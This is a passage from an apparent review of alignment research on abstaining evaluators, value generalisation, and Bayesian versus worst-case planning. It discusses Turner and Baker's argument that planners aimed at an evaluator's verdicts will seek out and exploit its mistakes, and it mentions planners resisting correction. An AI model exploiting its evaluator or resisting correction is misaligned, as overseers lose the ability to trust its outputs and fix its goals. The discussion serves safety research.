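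Given the same two candidates, an evaluator that stayed within the familiar region would instead return "yes" only for a run that reached both the coin and the wall, and "cannot say" for a run that reached just one. This is safer if one of the candidates is dangerous, but it rules out any level where the planner can't reach both. Extending the concept lets the planner do more, but it may then act on a wrong interpretation.

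### Value generalisation

In 2026, Armstrong proposed a three-stage research programme called value generalisation. The system must first recognise when a situation has become unfamiliar in a way that matters to someone's values, and stop. It must then work out which values are relevant so that it can ask a useful question. It extends the values, with less and less human help, only in the last stage. The first stage is close to an evaluator that abstains, and Armstrong considers it valuable by itself.

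He argues that values need separate treatment because nothing in the world tests them as experiments test a theory. A system can discard an idea like the ether if it stops predicting anything, but it must not discard "human" or "suffering" merely because a description in terms of atoms predicts better. He also thinks that today's language models extend concepts badly when given a misleading description. He tested a Claude model with a version of the old joke in which Diogenes presents a plucked chicken as Plato's "featherless biped". His prompt described a small, pale, rather stupid "fellow" whom someone was holding by the neck. The model concluded that the fellow was human and did not raise the possibility that he was a chicken. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single prompt designed to mislead, and plenty of people would have made the same mistake.

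Armstrong relies mainly on earlier work for evidence that the programme can succeed. ACE also learned to separate tanks from dark skies in a recreation of the old parable about tank pictures, though he admits that an ordinary network with enough pictures could probably do the same without extending any concept. He also admits that the research is dangerous, because a system that got better at extending values would probably get better at everything else. He argues for starting now because alignment will eventually need this ability and weaker systems are safer to test.

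Byrnes is more pessimistic about extending values, and he suspects that an illusion leads people to underestimate the problem. When people ask themselves whether a strange future counts as "human flourishing", they consult their own sense of good and bad, so the phrase seems to fit every new case correctly. A system that has learned only the phrase's usual associations has no such sense. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he suggests that it might form a preference almost at random, or build new concepts and be indifferent to them.

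One reader objected that Claude models already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions absorbed from human writing and later training. Byrnes anticipated part of this objection, and thinks language models handle science-fiction cases well because the internet is full of science fiction, so the cases aren't really new to them. The two positions imply different behaviour only in situations nobody has written about, which are hard to put into a test.

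### Does caution favour the status quo?

A planner that avoids unclear situations will tend to keep the world as it is. A reader of *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* used the reversal heuristic to examine whether this is fair. Under this heuristic, someone who objects to a change asks whether they would want to undo it if it had already happened. If they would also object to undoing it, they may just prefer whatever already exists.

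The reader imagined a world where everyone is happier than people are today because their desires never conflict, but where nobody can conceive of liberty or prestige. Should its inhabitants become like us? Should we move to a world where robots grant every child's wishes from birth, so that no culture shapes what people value? The reader found such cases ambiguous and at first accepted some bias towards the present, but later worried that a strong bias would permit only changes that make nobody worse off, and would forbid others that do far more good than harm.

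Armstrong had already made the penalty a default that other preferences can outweigh, and distinguished altering contented house elves from creating them. In the discussion, he added that he wants to work out the values of actual people, not those that other beings might have had. He therefore gives special status to present values, including people's wishes about how their values should develop, and counts losing them as a loss from our present perspective. He also distinguishes values from circumstances. His method fixes a starting set of values, but it can trade them off against each other and accept changes that leave some people worse off.

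These replies answer the worry about forbidden improvements, but they don't justify giving present values special status. Armstrong says he aims at the values of one person at one time, and leaves open whose values to include and how much change to allow. A designer has to make those choices to define the penalty.

The objection is stronger against a ban than against a penalty. On AXRP, Armstrong cited the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extension of a moral concept. In 1776, the clear cases of people with political rights were men. A planner that could never leave the clear cases would have abstained on votes for women however good the arguments became. The principle of equality could have outweighed a penalty, but only if the planner could recognize that the principle applied to women too.

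## Is it a mistake to make a planner aim at an evaluator's verdicts?

In most of the designs described so far, a planner searches and an evaluator judges. In 2022, the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that this division causes much of the danger it is meant to contain. A planner that aims at good verdicts will look for anything that produces them, including the evaluator's mistakes. If they are right, an evaluator that abstains has the same problem as any other.

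### Two ways to bring up a child

Turner and Baker's main example is an AI meant to make diamonds. The designers build an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds a plan will yield, then train a planner to propose plans that the evaluator rates highly. If the training works perfectly, the planner pursues high ratings, and makes diamonds only if no other plan gets a better rating. Turner and Baker think that in a large enough space of plans, some other plan will get a better rating.

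They compare this to a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. In one version, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well. In the other, she makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. At first the two boys act alike. Then the second boy notices that his mother, who has a crush on the gym teacher, unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym. He works a little less and spends more time there. Once he becomes far cleverer, he finds that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a rating of ten million, instead of the usual eight or nine. The first boy has no reason to look for such a trick.

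The second boy only consults a model of his mother in his head and never interferes with her, so protecting an evaluator from tampering doesn't solve the problem. Turner and Baker say that choosing a simpler goal doesn't solve it either. They expect the same failure with petting dogs, planting flowers or playing tic-tac-toe, and conclude that the difficulty comes from the design rather than the complexity of human values.

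Turner personally judges it about 95 percent likely that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence, and about 90 percent likely even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. He argues that judging a plan is no longer easier than making one if the planner knows how the evaluator works and designs the plan to mislead it. Christiano's approach, by contrast, depends on the bet that an evaluator with many times the planner's resources could reliably withstand such attempts.

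### Does it help to reject suspicious plans?

Turner and Baker consider an evaluator that gives the lowest possible score to any plan that sets off an alarm, such as one that begins by programming a superintelligence. They reply that making this work amounts to specifying the right evaluation for every possible plan, which the designers were already unable to do.

Complete correctness is too strong a requirement for an evaluator that may abstain. Suppose there are a million possible plans and 1,000 of them are good. Only one acceptance region is completely correct, the one that contains all 1,000 good plans and nothing else. But an evaluator is sound if it accepts no bad plan, and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 regions are sound and contain at least one plan. The designers need only one of these, so they can leave out any good plan they are unsure about.

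The objection still partly holds, because soundness is a claim about every plan the planner can propose. Although the designers don't have to recognise all the good plans, they must still exclude all 999,000 bad ones.

How hard it is to build an evaluator that a planner can't fool depends on how new the accepted plans have to be. Someone pointed out to Turner that an evaluator could give a score of 1 to one exact way of sitting on a chair and chewing gum, and 0 to everything else. No planner could fool it. Turner agreed, and recalled that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had made a similar point months earlier. Turner then narrowed his claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves. A planner has nothing to exploit in a list of approved plans, but he expects an evaluator to become exploitable once it has to verify outcomes that its designers could not have brought about.

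Making burritos is close to the safe end of this range. The designers could approve a dozen recipes and a few suppliers and let the planner pick the cheapest combination. Even then, "buy beans from this supplier" covers many sequences of actions, so the evaluator has to judge more than the words on the list. Designing a drug for a new disease is close to the other end, because nobody can list the acceptable molecules in advance.

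It is also debatable whether the burrito planner aims at verdicts. Turner later defined the design he was criticizing as one in which the evaluator's output is the main or only quantity the planner tries to increase. The burrito planner maximizes u(x), which covers things like price, and a "yes" from the evaluator is only a condition the plan must meet. But if fake burritos are cheaper than real ones, a planner that understands the condition has a reason to look for fakes that pass.

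According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR AI, a main system is more likely to exploit a helper model if its training rewards it for the helper's output or if it understands its own situation, and less likely to if its goal has little to do with that output. Designers could therefore reduce the risk, without changing the acceptance region, by not telling the planner which of its proposals failed. A cheap fake could still pass by luck and be chosen because it costs less, but the planner would not be learning how to get its proposals accepted.

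### Giving the planner the goal itself

Turner proposes building something like the first boy instead. In a follow-up, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), he describes a value as a large collection of small influences on decisions. Someone who values candy reaches for it when they see it and makes plans to get some when they're hungry. They would still value candy if they stopped salivating at the word. But when a planner maximizes an evaluator's ratings, one plan wrongly rated at ten million is enough to ruin the result.

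Turner also expects an intelligent agent to protect its own values. An agent that wants diamonds can predict the effects of its thoughts as well as its actions. If it predicts that imagining a persuasive superintelligence in detail would trick it into a bad plan, and so lead to fewer diamonds, it thinks about better ways to make diamonds instead.

He sketches a program for such an agent. It starts with a plan to do nothing and uses a generative model to produce five possible changes. It adopts the first change that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats this until none of the proposed changes does. The program contains an evaluator, and it would adopt a change even if the higher prediction was mistaken. Any safety must therefore come largely from the generative model producing mostly sensible changes.

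An agent of this kind can still be badly wrong. One reader imagined the first boy reading some popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would cure his distraction, and asking a friend to operate. Turner accepted that this could happen and claimed only that the boy would not be searching for such mistakes. An evaluator that abstains is therefore still useful. A planner that is really trying to make a safe burrito may overrate one assembled molecule by molecule, and a separate evaluator would stop the planner by answering "cannot say".

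### Can instilled values go wrong in the same way?

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner had compared a flawed evaluator with a perfectly instilled value. Training can also instil the wrong value. The mother might get a boy who values difficult work, enrols in ever harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. If designers mistake a picture of diamonds for real diamonds and reward it, the AI may come to value pictures of diamonds. If they reward thoughts about pretty, transparent rocks, the AI may later fill the universe with quartz.

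Charles Foster defended Turner by arguing that designers have more to get right when they use an evaluator. They must make the planner care about the evaluator's verdicts and also make those verdicts impossible to exploit. If they give the planner a direct goal such as diamonds instead, they only have to make it care about diamonds, and it can then use its own intelligence to avoid being fooled about them.

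Shah accepted the count but doubted that it settled the matter. He argued that to instil the right value, designers must judge the AI's behavior correctly during training, or they will reward the wrong things, and that if they can judge that well, they already have most of what a secure evaluator requires. He called the argument loose and admitted that an 80 percent solution might be good enough for training, while an evaluator under attack might need more than 99 percent.

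A trainer sees the plans that a half-trained system happens to try, whereas an evaluator in use judges the plans that a finished planner has selected, and this difference seems important. On the other hand, designers can correct or replace an evaluator that turns out to be wrong, while a capable planner with the wrong values may resist correction.

Shah also gave a reason for preferring evaluators, and it bears directly on abstention. Designers often don't know exactly what they want. An evaluator can give the verdict that it isn't yet clear whether diamonds or sapphires are better, and favour plans that help people decide. A planner whose fixed goal is diamonds can't do this. By the end of the exchange, Foster still found direct goals more promising on balance, while Shah said he would go with evaluators if forced to choose.

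Turner had suggested that a realistic agent considers only a few plans instead of all possible ones. Shah replied that somebody still has to explain where those few come from. He thought that choosing plans that closely resemble ones people have tried before would meaningfully improve safety for a while, which is roughly the hope behind conservative planning. But he expected people to eventually want very novel plans, which would bring back the original problem.

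### Containing an evaluator without maximizing it

Byrnes thought Turner's real objection was to evaluators that are simple, never updated and exposed to an enormous range of plans. An evaluator that compared each plan with a billion stored patterns could lose a few of them without harm, just as the candy lover can lose a habit. He also thought Turner had hidden the conflict. If an AI's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, the AI will find what it considers a clever way of making diamonds and the programmer considers a loophole.

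In another comment, Byrnes distinguished two situations that he thought Turner had conflated. Everyone does what they feel motivated to do, so in a sense everyone's brain rates plans and acts on the ratings, as nearly any agent does. A hedonist also makes those ratings the goal, by working out what will produce good feelings and then doing it. Turner replied that he had kept expecting to find a disagreement but hadn't really found one.

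He blamed the apparent dispute on his own unclear writing and added a clarification to the first essay. If he thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he uses an evaluator without aiming at its output. He would be aiming at its output if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. He admitted elsewhere that he was still somewhat confused about exactly where the line between the two falls, so he had relied on examples.

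Turner also stressed that he was criticising a way of motivating agents and didn't object to using evaluators in training. Designers can reward an AI for touching a diamond without producing an AI that wants rewards, because the reward only shapes the AI's habits. But this doesn't make training against an evaluator safe. Best-of-N has no motive, yet it picks answers that reward models overrate, and the evolutionary search that produced fooling images had no motive either. Selection alone can find an evaluator's mistakes, though an intelligent planner trying to find them will presumably do so faster.

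### Judging the search as well as the plan

Wei Dai, who also commented on the essays, described the problem from a person's point of view. Considering more plans makes him more likely to find an unusually good one, but also more likely to fall for one that only seems good. He would therefore like to improve his judgment, but it is unclear what standard he should use to measure improvement.

Vivek Hebbar suggested an answer in which the evaluator assesses the search itself. Suppose an agent's judgment roughly approximates some ideal standard. The agent can ask how good it would be to search very widely and carry out the plan it rates highest. Because it knows its judgment has flaws, it predicts that such a search would select a plan it overrates, and it gives the idea a low rating. In the burrito case, an evaluator could answer "cannot say" when asked about "the best of ten billion arrangements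 of atoms", even if it would accept the winning burrito when shown it alone. Dai objected that he doesn't know what his ideal standard is, so he can't say what it would mean to approximate it.

A reader of Turner's follow-up doubted that an agent would keep its values in the form of habits. If the hard-working boy moves to a tropical island to study remotely, with a grandmother who bakes him cakes and never disciplines him, few of his old habits apply. To keep working, he has to recognise that he values hard work and make it an explicit goal. The reader argued that a maturing AI would likewise work out what its habits were for and combine them into a single objective, which could then go wrong under heavy optimization. Another reader answered that the agent would make this change only if its old habits led it to, and that few children who value kindness and friendship give those values up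 for a theory when they grow up. That is reasonable evidence about people, but an AI might try to rebuild its values from scratch, which most people never do.

### Would good probabilities make abstention unnecessary?

A planner could also do without a "cannot say" if its probabilities already reflected every doubt. The reader of *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* who traced Armstrong's automatic penalty to the danger of overestimates called the penalty "more of a theorem than an axiom". The reader added that a planner would not need the penalty if it had a full probability distribution for each value instead of a single estimate. A small chance of a terrible result would already lower the average for a doubtful outcome.

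Armstrong later argued for something similar in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), which compares two ways of choosing when it is uncertain what matters. A Bayesian planner averages each outcome's scores under the possible sets of values, weighted by their probabilities. A worst-case planner rates each outcome by its lowest score under any of those sets. A rule that accepts an outcome only if it is acceptable under every hypothesis is a yes-or-no version of the worst-case approach.

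His model has three kinds of quantity. Some are simply valuable, and more is better. Others are necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds, and the valuable ones count for nothing if a necessary one falls below zero. The third kind, such as suffering, becomes disastrous if it goes too far in the wrong direction. The AI has a list of candidates for each kind but doesn't know which of them are real. For one guess about which are real, the score is

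(sum of the valuable quantities) × (1 if no necessary quantity is negative, otherwise 0) − (sum of e^(−v) over the potentially disastrous quantities v).

Suppose that exactly one of 100 candidate properties of a burrito is necessary. A cheap burrito lacks one of the 100 and otherwise scores 14, while a kitchen burrito has them all and scores 10. The cheap burrito averages 0.99 × 14, or about 13.9, so the Bayesian planner picks it. The worst-case planner gives it zero, because the missing property might be the necessary one, and picks the kitchen burrito. With only two candidates, the cheap burrito would average 7 and both planners would pick the kitchen burrito. In Armstrong's extreme case there are a trillion trillion candidates, and the worst-case planner still won't risk leaving one out. If one candidate is already negative, that planner will also sacrifice almost any amount of value for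 a tiny chance of repairing it.

Armstrong argues from this that anyone who prefers the worst-case rule must have some problem with averaging in mind, and can include that problem in the average by judging how bad it is and what they would give up to avoid it. He says the argument is not fully proven, and allows that people may be so poor at listing their own preferences that the cruder worst-case rule is safer in practice. He also accepts that no averaging helps if an important quantity is missing from the list. For example, an AI whose target covers only world GDP and human survival will give no weight to happiness.

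In the burrito case, the list might not mention ricin. A designer could follow Armstrong's advice and add the hypothesis that something unlisted is wrong with unfamiliar burritos. If the designer gives this hypothesis a 2 percent chance and a penalty of 1,000 points, the value of the molecular burrito falls by 20 points and the planner cooks. At 0.1 percent, the value falls by only 1 point and the planner builds the machine. A ban on unfamiliar burritos doesn't depend on estimating that chance accurately.

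### Why averaging may not be enough

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski had raised doubts about Armstrong's earlier versions of the argument. If it is dangerous to optimize a nearly right function, he asks, why should it be safe to optimize an average of several such functions? The average is just another nearly right function. It might withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski sees no reason to think it wouldn't fail.

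Even if one of the hypotheses is correct, the others can outweigh it. Suppose hypothesis A is correct but has a probability of 40 percent, while hypothesis B has 60 percent. The table compares three plans that each hypothesis scores from 0 to 1. It also includes an alternative that Demski mentions, in which the planner raises each score to the power of that hypothesis's probability and multiplies the results.

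| Plan | Score under A | Score under B | Average | Weighted product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.4 |
| Strange | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Maximizing the average score selects the strange plan, which is worthless under the correct hypothesis. Maximizing the weighted product selects the compromise, because a zero under any hypothesis makes the whole product zero. Maximizing the lowest score selects the ordinary plan.

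Armstrong replied that this can happen only if the correct hypothesis treats a total loss as mild. If that hypothesis assigns −10 instead of 0 to the loss of something essential, the strange plan's average falls to −3.4 and the planner avoids it. He thinks designers have to include this kind of information to have any chance of defeating Goodhart's law. Demski agreed that including it helps, but said it wasn't clear that this solves the problem completely.

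Demski gives more credit to calibration. If options with estimates above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated planner lowers such estimates, and the option it then ranks highest may have an estimate of 0.989. But it can learn this correction only for the kinds of estimates it has seen often. It has seen few extreme plans, so it may not correct the errors in their estimates.

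Another commenter expected a well-calibrated AI to avoid this problem. Familiar plans would score well under every hypothesis, and if even one plausible hypothesis gave an unfamiliar plan a very low score, the AI would have good reason to ask a person about it. Demski answered that asking has a downside, so at some point the AI will stop asking and act on the hypotheses that remain. There are many more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones, so an unfamiliar plan may well have the highest average score even if some hypotheses score it very low. The averaging agents that did well on simulated control tasks also had a limit on how far they planned into unknown situations.

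The same commenter made a point that favours a separate abstention rule. The hypotheses don't have to include people's true preferences, as long as whenever those preferences would rule out a plan, at least one hypothesis does too. This is enough to prevent every false acceptance under a rule that requires unanimity, but not under averaging, because an improbable hypothesis may barely lower the average.

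### When the worst case is the right case

A comment under Armstrong's post describes a situation where worst-case reasoning seems correct. A vehicle has to cross ground where an opponent has buried a limited number of landmines, some of which are duds. If the driver can predict where the mines are, even roughly, averaging over the possible placements works. But if the driver knows only that the opponent wants to maximize the chance of an explosion, the driver should plan for the most harmful placement, because the opponent will have chosen it.

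Suppose there are two roads and one mine, which goes off half the time when a vehicle drives over it. A driver who is 90 percent sure that the mine is under the south road takes the north road and expects a 5 percent chance of an explosion. If an opponent foresees this and mines the north road, the chance is 50 percent. A driver who chooses a road by tossing a coin faces a 25 percent chance wherever the mine is.

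Averaging gives the driver no reason to toss a coin, because a driver who thinks both roads are equally likely to be mined expects the same risk from tossing a coin as from always taking the north road. But the opponent could exploit a driver who always goes north. Comparing the worst case for each road doesn't help either, since it is 50 percent for both. The driver has to compare whole strategies, including random ones. Demski likewise argues that defeating an opponent seems to require randomness, and cites quantilizers as an example.

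A planner resembles the opponent when it aims at a "yes" from the evaluator, because its choices then depend on the evaluator's rules. Error rates that the designer measured beforehand no longer give the odds of a mistake. Botulinum that turns up in a kitchen by accident isn't a response to those rules, so a designer can reasonably estimate how often it occurs and average over the possibilities.
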